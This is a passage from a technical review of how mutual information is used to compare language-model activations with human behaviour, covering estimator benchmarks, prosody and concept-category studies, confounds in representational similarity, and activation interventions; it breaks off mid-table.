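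An untrained copy of the model is another useful comparison. Jeon and colleagues found that, on sleep and emotion tasks, half of their models did no better than copies with random weights. On emotion and imagined movement, none beat a simple measure of the signal's power in five frequency bands. In a study of reading, the equivalent comparisons would be a copy of the model with random weights and a list of word lengths and frequencies.

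### How well the checks and estimators perform

The protocol of Abdelaleem and colleagues combines their stopping rule, the search for a long enough embedding and the extrapolation from subsets. It produced the estimate described earlier of 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from only 256 pairs of 500-dimensional vectors, when the true value was 4 bits. This accuracy depended on the low latent dimension, which was ten.

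They also ran the protocol on the 40 tasks that Czyż and colleagues published in 2023. Before then, researchers had mostly tested estimators on Gaussian data or on pairs of single numbers. Czyż and colleagues made harder tests by applying injective maps to distributions with known mutual information. Some maps lengthened the tails, some split one peak into two, and one rolled a line into a flat spiral. The results showed that Gaussian tests had made estimators look better than they were. Canonical correlation did very well with small samples, even on slightly distorted Gaussian data.

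On these tasks, the protocol was usually at least as accurate as an ordinary use of InfoNCE, the estimator it builds on. Its warnings were less useful. According to the published table, six estimates failed the straight-line check, yet all six were within 0.04 nats of the true value. The two least accurate estimates passed. They were 0.69 ± 0.04 and 0.64 ± 0.04 nats, both on spiral tasks with a true value of 1.02 nats. A wider critic brought both close to the true value. The straight-line check detects errors that depend on the sample size, but a critic that is too simple makes a similar error at every size, so researchers should vary the critic as well as the sample size.

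The benchmark that Foresti and colleagues released in July 2026 covers a wider range, with true values of up to 10 nats in its main synthetic tests, and also includes real images. They conclude that there is "no universal winner". Nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than critics when the variables had few dimensions, and took much less computation. Critics failed to estimate high values, and more data hardly helped. For pairs of single numbers, InfoNCE's average error was about 1.2 nats with 1,000 samples and 1.1 with 10,000. Diffusion-based methods coped best with high values and many dimensions, but they need more data, as described earlier.

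The finding most relevant to language models is that MINE did much better in these tests when another network had already removed irrelevant detail from the data. On raw images of handwritten digits that shared up to 2.3 nats, its errors were between 0.24 and 0.40 nats whenever the true mutual information was above zero. On colour photographs that a trained network had first reduced to 512 numbers, its errors were at most 0.05 nats. With only 16 numbers, the nearest-neighbour estimator KSG was accurate to within 0.01 nats. In theory, MINE's critic can learn to ignore irrelevant detail itself. A language model's layer has not been reduced to the information relevant to reading times or ratings. A researcher can do this by training a predictor of the human variable on one set of texts and applying the estimator to its predictions on another.

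## What studies of human language and concepts have measured

Very few published studies estimate, in bits or nats, how much information a language model carries about something people do. The closest ones concern the prosody of speech and how people group everyday things into categories. Five papers on prosody, published between 2023 and 2026, share four authors (Tiago Pimentel, Tamar Regev, Alex Warstadt and Ethan Wilcox), so they are one research programme, not five independent tests. These papers fine-tune any model that takes context into account, which changes its activations. The paper on categories uses models as their developers released them.

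### Prosody in audiobooks

Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, asked how much of a speaker's prosody one can predict from the words. They used 585 hours of English audiobooks read by 2,456 speakers, training on 2.4 million words and testing on 103,000. For each word they measured its energy (average log amplitude), its duration per syllable, the pause after it, and its prominence, a score that combines energy, duration and pitch. They also measured its prominence relative to the three preceding words, and the pitch curve around its stressed syllable, which they summarised with eight coefficients that describe the curve as a sum of waves.

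Each sentence has only one recording, so the data do not show how much prosody varies when the text stays the same. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained networks to predict a probability distribution for each feature, so that the prediction for one text could draw on recordings of similar texts. One network received only the word's fastText vector. Fine-tuned GPT-2 models received the word and the text before it, and fine-tuned bidirectional models such as BERT received the text on both sides. A network's loss on held-out data estimates the feature's remaining entropy once the text is known. They estimated the entropy without any text from a kernel density estimate, a smooth curve made by placing a small Gaussian on every training value.

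The table gives their entropies in nats, with the best model of each type. The last two columns are the differences, which estimate the mutual information.

| Feature | No text | Word | Word and earlier text | Text on both sides | Information from word | Information from text on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | 0.536 | −0.048 | −0.124 | −0.165 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Relative prominence | 1.355 | 1.145 | 0.924 | 0.878 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
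| Energy | 0.814 | 0.749 | 0.618 | 0.516 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Duration | −0.920 | −1.416 | −1.506 | −1.657 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Pause | −5.189 | −5.537 | −5.676 | −5.813 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Pitch curve | 11.619 | 2.477 | 0.719 | 0.662 | 9.14 | 10.96 |

For example, the text on both sides supplies 1.355 − 0.878 = 0.48 nats, or 0.69 bits, of information about relative prominence. If the variables were Gaussian, the text would explain about 61% of the variance. The word alone supplies less than half of this information, but most of the information about absolute prominence.

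Some of the entropies are negative because the entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and falls below zero when the values lie within a narrow enough range. Measuring duration in milliseconds instead of seconds would add ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats to every entropy in the duration row without changing the mutual information.

The figures for energy, duration and the two kinds of prominence seem believable. A kernel density estimate should work well for a single number with two million training values, so the main error should come from the networks' imperfect predictions, which make the estimated information too low. Wolf and colleagues' results were lower than those of an existing kernel-smoothing package for every feature the package could handle. However, the bidirectional models also received punctuation, and a comma helps to predict a pause even though listeners never hear the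 comma.

The pause estimates are too high. No pause follows 89.4% of words, so whether there is a pause has an entropy of only 0.34 nats. The estimate for the word alone is 0.35 nats, which would mean that the word perfectly predicts whether a pause follows. With text on both sides, the estimate is 0.62 nats. Even if that text perfectly predicted whether a pause follows, the remaining 0.28 nats would have to come from the lengths of pauses. Only 10.6% of words are followed by a pause, so this is about 2.7 nats per pause, equivalent to predicting its length with a correlation of 0.998. The likely cause is that so many values are exactly zero. A smooth density can rise almost without limit around zero, so the estimated entropies depend on how narrow a peak each model fits.

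Wolf and colleagues present all these values as information between prosody and text. They used a language model to estimate the values and kept whichever version predicted best. This is a sensible way to study speech, but it doesn't test whether a model's internals resemble anything in people. The exact information between prosody and a model's activations would be the same for any model that gives different texts different activations, even an untrained one.

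### The pitch estimate

According to the table, a word's identity gives 9.14 nats (13.2 bits) of information about its pitch curve. This is almost certainly impossible, because the information can't exceed the entropy of the word's identity. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word is 1/n as common as the first, so even a vocabulary of 100,000 words has an entropy of only about 8 nats.

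Another result in the same paper is inconsistent with the theory. Wolf and colleagues varied the number of coefficients in the pitch summary and estimated the information from text on both sides. The estimate rose from 4.70 nats with two coefficients to 7.01 with four and 8.68 with eight, then fell to 6.69 with sixteen. The true information cannot fall, because the sixteen coefficients include the first eight. They attribute the high pitch values to the richness of the eight-number summary, citing its high entropy, but that entropy depends on the units and so does not measure richness.

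One possible explanation is that the two entropies come from different density models. *Using Information Theory to Characterize Prosodic Typology* (Wilcox, Ding and colleagues, 2025) points out that a kernel density estimate can take almost any shape, whereas Wolf and colleagues' networks could return only a Gaussian or a gamma distribution. This restriction makes the prediction from text worse, so it should make the estimate of the information too small. The estimate for pitch is too large instead, so the entropy without text must be much too high.

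Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the entropies "could be arbitrarily loose". They describe the estimated information as a lower bound, but a loose bound on the first entropy can make the estimate too high. Kernel density estimates get worse as dimensions are added, and pitch was the only feature with more than one. However, with a well-chosen kernel width, the loss in eight dimensions should exceed that of a single Gaussian fitted to the same data by at most about 3 nats. An excess of 9 nats therefore suggests a further problem, such as a difference in scale between the two calculations.

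The entropy reported in the follow-up study makes a scale problem more plausible. In *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025) standardised pitch for each speaker, then replaced the pitch curve with one average value per word. These averages should have a variance of about 1 or less, and the maximum entropy for a variable with a variance of 1 is ½ ln(2πe) = 1.42 nats. The reported entropy is 3.47 nats, so the calculation probably used values on some other scale.

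Wilcox and colleagues re-estimated the information between words and pitch with better-matched density models. They used 5,000 sentences in each of ten languages, read aloud by volunteers, and summarised each word's pitch curve with four coefficients. Their main network predicted a mixture of 20 Gaussians from the word's fastText vector. Their estimates for English, French, German and Italian averaged 0.23 nats, and no language without lexical tone exceeded 0.34. The other study's figure of 9.14 nats is over 25 times that upper value. Differences in the recordings and in how the two studies measured pitch can't plausibly explain such a gap.

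The new estimates also agree with what linguists already know about tonal languages such as Cantonese, in which pitch distinguishes words. The syllable *yau*, for example, means "paint" with a high-rising tone and "again" with a low-level one. The four tonal languages averaged 0.88 nats, and all four scored higher than the rest. Two simpler methods, which fitted a separate density to each common word, gave a similar ordering.

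The ordering largely disappeared when Wilcox and colleagues used a fine-tuned multilingual BERT, which receives the whole sentence. The average information was higher, but tonal languages and languages like English now had almost the same average. This is reasonable because context reveals other influences on pitch, such as whether the sentence is a question, so a high value from a contextual model need not reflect the relationship a researcher had in mind. Keeping only words that formed a single token also raised the estimate for most languages, although the true relationship between a word and its pitch does not depend on how the model divides words into tokens.

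### How far back the relevant context reaches

Regev and colleagues used the same audiobooks to measure how much surrounding text helps predict a word's prosody. They removed punctuation and gave a fine-tuned model between zero and nine words on either side, up to ten words in all, including the word itself. They trained one model per feature for all 55 combinations.

Averaged over the six features, the information stopped rising after about five to eight earlier words, but after only one or two later words. For pitch, loudness and prominence, between three and eight earlier words were useful. Earlier words added no information about a word's duration beyond what the word itself provided. For pauses, two earlier words were enough, while later words were useful up to about the fourth, although earlier words still provided more information overall. This longer range may partly reflect sentence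 boundaries, since the researchers kept capital letters, which show where the next sentence begins.

These comparisons are more reliable than the absolute values, because the entropy without text is the same for every length of context, so an error in it shifts every estimate equally. But the estimates sometimes fell as the context grew, which true mutual information cannot do. Regev and colleagues attribute this to training, during which the models apparently did not learn to ignore unhelpful words. The curve may therefore level off where this model stops benefiting from context, even if more distant words still carry information.

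Regev and colleagues suggest that prosody repeats information from earlier words because listeners may have partly forgotten them. Prosody shares information with only the next few words, and they link this to speakers choosing their words shortly before saying them. The audiobooks are weak evidence for this second idea because the narrators could see the coming words. The results are compatible with both ideas but don't test them, because the study measured neither listeners' memory nor speakers' planning.

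### Labels instead of continuous measurements

Predicting a label instead of a pitch or duration avoids most of these problems, because a label's entropy is easy to estimate from its frequencies. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) predicted sarcasm, emotion and whether an utterance is a question. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to predict each label from the words, and Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to predict it from the sound.

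The sarcasm data consisted of 690 utterances from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, so the label had an entropy of 1 bit. The audio supplied 0.22 bits about the label and the words about 0.02. The gap was similarly large for emotion, which had ten possible labels, with the audio supplying 0.46 bits more than the words. For questions, the audio supplied 2.4 times as much information as the words, a difference of 0.38 bits, so the two figures must be about 0.65 and 0.27 bits. It makes sense that the words did better here, since word order often shows that an English sentence is a question.

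Yadavalli and colleagues treat the difference between the information estimated from audio and from text as the unique contribution of prosody. Each estimate is a lower bound if the held-out test is fair, but their difference is not. If GPT-2 missed cues in the words, the difference could count them as prosody. They also chose among 20 training runs per model size by loss on the test data, which makes the estimates somewhat too high. This matters most for sarcasm, where each test set had only about 138 utterances. Each utterance was a single sentence, although sarcasm is often clear from what came before.

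In the newest study in this series, *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure*, Min, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) predicted a sentence's grammatical structure, written as a sequence of labels and brackets, from the durations of its words and the pauses between them. The data were 44,000 sentences from audiobooks and 298,000 from unscripted video calls between strangers. Durations and pauses reduced the uncertainty about structure by up to 10.2% in the conversations and by a smaller percentage in the audiobooks. They gave more information about where phrases begin and end than about what kind of phrase each one is.

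If prosody directly mirrored syntax, as a strict version of one theory holds, prosody should remove nearly all of the uncertainty about syntax. A reduction of about a tenth fits better with theories in which the two influence each other but follow separate rules. Min and colleagues found no evidence that duration and pauses add any information once the words are known. However, the text component was extensively trained beforehand, while the prosody component had only two small layers and no prior training. A stronger prosody component might detect information that this one missed.

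Reading research has come close to measuring the mutual information between human behaviour and model activations, but has not quite done so. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) used a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model to estimate the mutual information between words and their printed forms in Chinese and English, then related the information in each printed form to how long people spent reading it. Both variables in the mutual information estimate are therefore properties of the stimulus. *Probing for Reading Times* does predict behaviour from activations, but it uses regressions, whose results are not in bits. It also compares the activations with a quantity called "information value", which is not mutual information but the average distance between the word that occurred and alternatives sampled from the model.

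### Human categories and model clusters

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three classic psychology experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978). The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. People rated how good an example each item was of a given category. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

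Shani and colleagues ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on each model's vectors for the items, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They did this for the static embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before any processing, and for every later layer, using the sentence "This is a [word]" as input. They scored the overlap between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

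The average score was about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, did about as well as large models at their best layers. Choosing each model's best layer on the same items should favour larger models, so it doesn't explain BERT-large's high score. When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did score higher. They attribute this to having less training text in those languages.

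The average of 0.45 for static embeddings is hard to reconcile with a table in the paper's appendix. The table gives BERT-large static scores of only 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16 on the three datasets, and no model in it scores above 0.29 on any of them. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The table also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative. In both sets of results, however, BERT-large scores higher than many much larger models.

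These scores reflect how a model arranges its vectors, not how much information they contain. Any model that gives every item its own vector carries all the information about the category label, which is at most log₂ 34 ≈ 5.1 bits. Shani and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B through 57 stages of training. Its adjusted mutual information rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. The best layer moved from about the 29th to the 23rd. If OLMo-7B gave every item its own vector throughout training, the exact information never changed. Training moved items of the same category closer together, so that a simple clustering algorithm could find the categories.

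### Typicality

The experiments gave people the categories, so the overlap score mostly tests whether a model's vectors fit groupings that psychologists had chosen. The typicality ratings are closer to a human response in the sense used here. Shani and colleagues compared them with the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and its category name, a measure based on the angle between the two vectors. The table gives rank correlations for some of the static embeddings.

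| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Most models had correlations below 0.2. Under the Gaussian formula, a correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 0.02 bits, compared with about 0.1 bits for Word2Vec's 0.35. The correlations were often even weaker at the layer that best matched the categories. BERT-large's, for example, fell to −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03.

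Low correlations here don't show that the activations lack information about typicality, because the test uses a single similarity score and fits nothing to the ratings. A regression trained on some categories and tested on others might recover much more. The paper also describes the test inconsistently, as similarity to the category's name in the main text but as similarity to the centre of the cluster in the table captions. According to the captions, higher human scores mean *less* typical items, so a positive correlation would indicate disagreement unless the researchers reversed the scale.

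### The compression term

Shani and colleagues use mutual information in a second way that is easy to confuse with the overlap score. They write I(X;C) for the information between an item's identity, X, and its cluster, C, and use it to measure how much a grouping compresses the items. For N items in clusters of sizes n_c,

I(X;C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

The mutual information between items and their clusters, I(X;C), depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Dividing four birds and four pieces of furniture into birds and furniture gives I(X;C) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Dividing them into two mixed groups, each with two birds and two pieces of furniture, also gives 1 bit, although that grouping carries no information about the human categories. Similar values for people and a model therefore show only that their groups have similar sizes.

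Shani and colleagues add this term to a "distortion" term, the average squared distance between each item's vector and the centre of its cluster. A low total is supposed to indicate an efficient balance between compression and meaning. The models' clusters had lower totals than the human categories, and the researchers conclude that models are biased towards statistical compression while people preserve richer meaning.

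This comparison favours the models. Distortion is measured in an embedding space, and k-means groups items to minimise it. Human categories come from outside that space, so they will nearly always have higher distortion for the same number of groups, even if a model organises concepts much as people do. The balance between distortion and I(X;C) also depends on the scale of the activations, because doubling them all would quadruple the distortion and leave I(X;C) unchanged.

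## Whether shared information means a shared representation

Even if a study holds out whole texts, passes every check and finds that a layer shares half a bit of information with people's ratings, this does not show that the model represents the texts as people do. The people and the model might respond to different features that happen to occur together, and the model might carry information that it never uses.

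### The stimulus as a common cause

In the common-stimulus design, the stimulus determines the activations. Once we know the stimulus, the activations therefore add nothing to what we know about people's responses:

I(H;A|S) = H(H|S) − H(H|A,S) = 0.

The same holds in the authored-text design, where S is the text the model reads. All the information the activations share with people's responses is therefore information about the stimulus.

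Human behaviour and a model's activations can depend on each other only through the stimulus and still reflect a shared representation. When two people rate the same sentences separately, their ratings also depend on each other only through the sentences, and the two people may well understand them in the same way. But mutual information does not identify which features of the stimulus produce it.

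Suppose half the sentences on a list are short, and 90% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones are well formed. People accept exactly the well-formed sentences, while a unit in the model is on exactly when the sentence is short. The unit and the answers share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information, even though the unit responds only to length and the people only to grammar. If a researcher rewrites the list so that half the sentences of each length are well formed, the mutual information falls to zero without any change in the people or the model.

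### The mimic effect

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately built systems that work differently and tested whether representational similarity analysis would score them as similar. This standard method correlates two systems' tables of distances between stimuli. They call a high score between systems that work differently a "mimic effect".

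In their simplest case, two systems process points on a plane. One measures the similarity of two points by the straight-line distance between them, and the other only by the angle between them, seen from the origin. When the points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), distant points also lay in different directions, so the two systems' tables of pairwise similarities were highly correlated. The correlation was low when the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which lie in the same direction.

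In the next experiment, one image classifier learned to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories. Other networks learned from the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position depended on the category. These networks classified the altered images perfectly but were near chance without the pixel, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects. In one version, the researchers chose the ten positions so that the distances between them resembled the first network's distances between categories. On images with the pixel, the similarity score between the network trained on this version and the first network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. Other arrangements of the pixels gave much lower scores.

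Mutual information would be even more likely to mislead. The result of a method that compares distances depends on where the pixels are, but an invertible relabelling leaves mutual information unchanged. If both networks identify which of the ten categories an image belongs to almost every time, their activations share at least about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, wherever the pixels are.

Dujmović and colleagues then took recordings from the brains of macaques that had viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. They trained networks on copies of the images with a small white patch added, which the monkeys had never seen. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did, provided that the distances between patch positions mirrored the distances between the recorded responses.

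Real confounds might not mirror a brain's responses so closely, so in the last experiment the researchers placed the pixels without using brain data. They followed the hierarchy of categories, with the pixels for animate things near each other and those for faces nearer still. The resulting network matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did. Many real features probably follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. The experiments show that such confounds could produce the reported similarities between networks and brains, but not that they do.

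A defender of these comparisons can reply that a representation consists only of the relations between a system's internal states. On this view, which philosophers call holism, two systems with the same pattern of distances between their states represent the world in the same way, even if they respond to different features. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern depends on the stimuli, so the same two systems can match on one set of stimuli and differ on another. Holism also leaves out what many psychologists want to know, such as whether people recognise an object by its shape or by its shine.

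### Conditioning on a known confound

If the researcher has measured a possible confound, C, the natural remedy is to estimate the information within each of its values and average:

I(H;A|C) = Σ p(c) I(H;A|C = c).

In the example with short and long sentences, the unit never varies among sentences of the same length, so the information conditional on length is zero. A unit that tracked grammar would share 1 bit with the answers overall and 0.469 bits after conditioning on length. The other 0.531 bits disappear because length already supplies them.

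Conditioning on word length can remove real correspondence between readers and a model along with the confound. Long words slow readers down, and a model may also track word length, for separate reasons. Whether to condition on length depends on whether the researcher counts this shared sensitivity to length as a similarity worth measuring.

The larger problem is that conditioning controls only for confounds that researchers have measured. Natural images and texts have very many features, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that eliminates unknown confounds from such data. They recommend testing on more varied stimuli and running experiments that change one feature at a time. They also suggest choosing stimuli for which different models make conflicting predictions.

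### Splitting the information by source

Conditioning removes a feature's contribution. Partial information decomposition instead measures how much of the information in the activations a chosen feature also supplies. Let F be the feature, such as the shape of an object. The method divides what A and F together reveal about H into redundancy (R), which both supply, unique parts (U_A and U_F), which only one supplies, and synergy (Q), which is available only from the two together:

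- I(H;A) = R + U_A
- I(H;F) = R + U_F
- I(H;A,F) = R + U_A + U_F + Q

Two identical copies of the on/off unit from the first example would carry 0.278 bits of redundant information about people's behaviour, and no unique or synergistic information. If people accept a sentence only when two independent units match, neither unit is informative alone, so the full bit they provide together is synergy.

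These three equations have four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information can't determine all four. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives only R − Q. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and the existing definitions can give different answers. I(H;A|F) equals U_A + Q, so the information left after conditioning on F may not all come from the activations alone.

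Redundancy doesn't remove confounds either. In the sentence-length example, let F be whether the sentence is well formed. F determines people's answers, so the length unit adds no information about them, and both U_A and Q are zero. All 0.531 bits count as redundant with grammar, although the unit responds only to length. Redundancy can identify the feature a model uses only if the stimuli vary the candidate features independently.

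### Faces with controlled features

Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) met this requirement in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* by generating their own stimuli. Their program produces realistic faces from separate settings for three-dimensional shape and surface texture. Fourteen people at the University of Glasgow judged how closely random faces resembled four colleagues they knew. On each trial, a person saw six faces, chose the one most like a given colleague, and rated the resemblance from 1 to 6. Each person did 1,800 trials per colleague.

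The researchers trained five networks on more than three million generated images. The networks had the same basic design but different tasks:

- one placed images of the same person close together;
- one named the person;
- one named the person and also classified features such as age, sex and viewing angle;
- an autoencoder compressed each image and reconstructed it;
- a second autoencoder reconstructed a frontal view of the face from any angle.

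For each participant and colleague, a regularised linear regression predicted the ratings from a network's most compressed layer, which had 64 or 512 numbers. Three other regressions used the true shape settings, the true texture settings, or 512 principal components of the raw pixels. The researchers tested each regression on held-out blocks of 200 trials. They sorted the predictions and the real ratings into three equally full bins each and calculated the mutual information between the two, which could be at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With so few bins the upward bias is about 0.01 nats, and they corrected for it. The result is close to the usable information for a linear predictor.

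They also measured redundancy between each network's predictions and predictions made from the true shape settings. This measure compares how the two predictions change the probability of the actual rating, and roughly, it counts an overlap only when both change it in the same direction.

The frontal-view autoencoder predicted the ratings best, closely followed by the ordinary autoencoder. Both did about as well as the true shape settings, and the other three networks did worse. Texture could not predict the ratings. The more information a network's predictions carried about the ratings, the more of it was redundant with shape. Adding the shape settings to either autoencoder's activations did not improve the predictions. Daube and colleagues conclude that the best networks and the people used the same features of the faces.

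The rise in redundancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network's redundancy with shape can't exceed its total information about the ratings, and the two therefore tend to rise together. The controlled stimuli provide stronger evidence. The faces differed only in shape and texture, and texture did not predict the ratings, so a network that predicted the ratings had little to rely on except shape.

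A much simpler model, the principal components of the pixels, also relied on shape. It predicted the ratings almost as well as the ordinary autoencoder, with similar redundancy. This makes sense because every face in the rating experiment faced forward under the same lighting, so a change in the shape of the nose always affected the same pixels.

On the original images, mutual information and redundancy made the pixel model look almost as human-like as the best network, but further tests distinguished them. Daube and colleagues reconstructed the face that each person or model seemed to associate with each colleague, by relating the shape of the chosen faces to their ratings. The pixel model's reconstructions were further from the human ones than those of any network. Twelve other people then tried to identify the colleagues from new images, some turned 30 degrees to the side, aged to 80 or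 changed to the opposite sex. The frontal-view autoencoder's choices matched theirs best overall. The pixel model matched them far less well than both autoencoders on the turned faces, but slightly better than the frontal-view autoencoder on the aged ones.

### How much two people share

A value measured between a person and a model is easier to interpret alongside the same value measured between two people. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a general standard based on this comparison. A model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, and should also behave like the person or animal. They report that on common tests of monkey vision, the similarity between models and monkeys is about 90% of the similarity between monkeys, and they consider one widely used set of images nearly exhausted as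 a test.

Qian, Geisler and Wei, in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, reached a very different conclusion with recordings for the same kinds of images. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the direction in each system's activity that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction indicates how strongly the system's activity favours one category. They then correlated the positions from two systems within each category, a form of conditioning on a confound, so that the systems could not score highly just because both distinguish the categories.

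After correction for noise, the correlation was 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 image classifiers. If the variables are Gaussian, these correlations correspond to 0.28 and 0.06 bits of mutual information. Classifiers that were more accurate on a standard test tended to be less similar to the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and similarity. The study used only two monkeys, so the 0.57 is uncertain. Even so, a model can seem nearly as similar to an animal as another animal is on one measure, yet share far less with it on a measure restricted to the decision.

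Comparing models with other people also has a limitation. In the face study, the best models predicted a participant's ratings better than another participant's ratings did. Each person had a slightly different idea of the colleagues' faces, and the researchers fitted a separate regression for each person. A fitted model can therefore exceed the level of agreement between people without representing faces in a more human way than people do.

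### What a claim about representation requires

Neuroscientists have long asked when brain activity represents something. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence into four kinds, using the example of a pattern of brain activity that might represent how ripe an apple is. Here, activations take the place of brain activity, F is the feature of interest (ripeness), and C is another feature (colour).

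| Property | What it means | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The activations reveal the feature | I(F;A) / H(F) |
| Specificity | The activations vary mainly with the feature | I(F;A) / H(A) |
| Invariance | For a given value of the feature, the activations don't depend on other features | 1 − I(C;A\|F) / H(A\|F) |
| Functionality | Later processing uses the information | Requires causal evidence |

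If every ripe apple in an experiment is red, activity that represents colour will look sensitive to ripeness. Using apples that stay green when ripe would expose the mistake. Pohl and colleagues stress that all the measures depend on which features the researcher includes.

The three ratios have the same defect as exact mutual information when applied to a whole layer of a language model. If a layer gives each of 1,024 equally likely sentences its own vector, its activations have an entropy of 10 bits. If half of the sentences are well formed, and half of each kind are short, sensitivity to grammar is 1/1 = 1, specificity is 1/10 = 0.1, and invariance to length is 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89. These values are the same at every such layer of every model, trained or not. Pohl and colleagues describe later stages of the visual system as more specific to complex features than earlier ones. Researchers could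 find such a trend in a language model only by looking at single units, adding noise or limiting the predictor.

The relations between the parts of a representation carry a measurable amount of information. Mann considers signs that name two of eight people in order, where "AB" means that A is taller than B. There are 56 equally likely signs, so each carries log₂ 56 ≈ 5.81 bits. Knowing which two letters appear supplies log₂ 28 ≈ 4.81 bits, and knowing their order supplies the remaining bit.

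However, a code with 56 arbitrary symbols and no internal structure would also carry 5.81 bits. Mann therefore concludes that information alone can't explain the advantages of structured representations such as maps, and finds that computational complexity theory does not yet explain them either. When people and models are compared, a system with a mental map and one with a lookup table can therefore share the maximum number of bits. A test on new pairs of letters would distinguish them, because only someone who has learned the rule from other pairs can read a new one.

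### Information that is present but unused

The fourth property, functionality, matters most for a claim about what a model does. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a brain area that receives stray activity from the area that represents ripeness. The first area carries information about both the apple and the person's decision to eat it but plays no part in the decision, and a correlation with behaviour can't rule this out.

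The behaviour in I(H;A) is human behaviour, which the model's activations do not cause. Testing whether the model uses the information means looking at its own output, which the formula does not include.

Studies that measure both shared information and shared representation find that the two do not always occur together. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, using a task in which people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. For each of 2,539 sets of words, they compared the majority's choice with the word whose vector made the smaller angle with the third word's vector. They also asked the models that could follow instructions to answer in words. The table gives the share of choices that matched the human majority for one family of models.

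| Model | Vectors at the best layer | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The smallest model's vectors did nearly as well, at 80%, but its answers agreed only 44% of the time, which is no better than guessing. If the two choices are equally common and errors are equally likely in both directions, 80% agreement corresponds to 0.278 bits and 44% to about 0.01 bits. Only 4% of the model's responses were invalid, so invalid answers don't explain the gap. The researchers chose the best layer using the same words they tested it on, but with over 2,500 sets of words, this should inflate the vectors' scores only slightly.

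The data-processing inequality allows this result, because a model computes its answer from its activations and can lose information in doing so. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that internal agreement may be an approximate upper limit on agreement in behaviour. Behavioural agreement can exceed that limit when the internal score comes from a simple comparison of angles. For example, the answers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model agreed with people slightly more often than its best layer did (0.83 against 0.82).

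### What interventions add

The strongest test of whether a model uses the activations is to change them directly while keeping the input the same. Pohl and colleagues cite an equivalent experiment in monkeys, in which electrically stimulating neurons that respond most to one direction of motion made the animals more likely to report that direction. In a language model, a researcher could find the direction in a layer's activation space that best predicts people's ratings, shift the activations along it, and see whether the output changes as expected. Shifts of the same size in random directions would serve as a control.

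Interventions can also show that a similarity score misses something important. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play two invented characters, a terse emergency nurse and Priya, an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. A transformer stores vectors for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. While the model answered a question about baking as the nurse, the researchers replaced these vectors in some or all layers with ones from a run as Priya. They measured how far the activations at layer 28 moved towards Priya's, how often words typical of her appeared, and what share of the words in the text were distinct.

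| Layers replaced | Shift towards Priya at layer 28 | Priya's words per 100 | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | −1.38 | 0.3 | not low |
| 9–20 | 3.83 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 21–31 | 4.09 | 10.5 | 0.39 |
| All | 3.96 | 24.8 | 0.65 |

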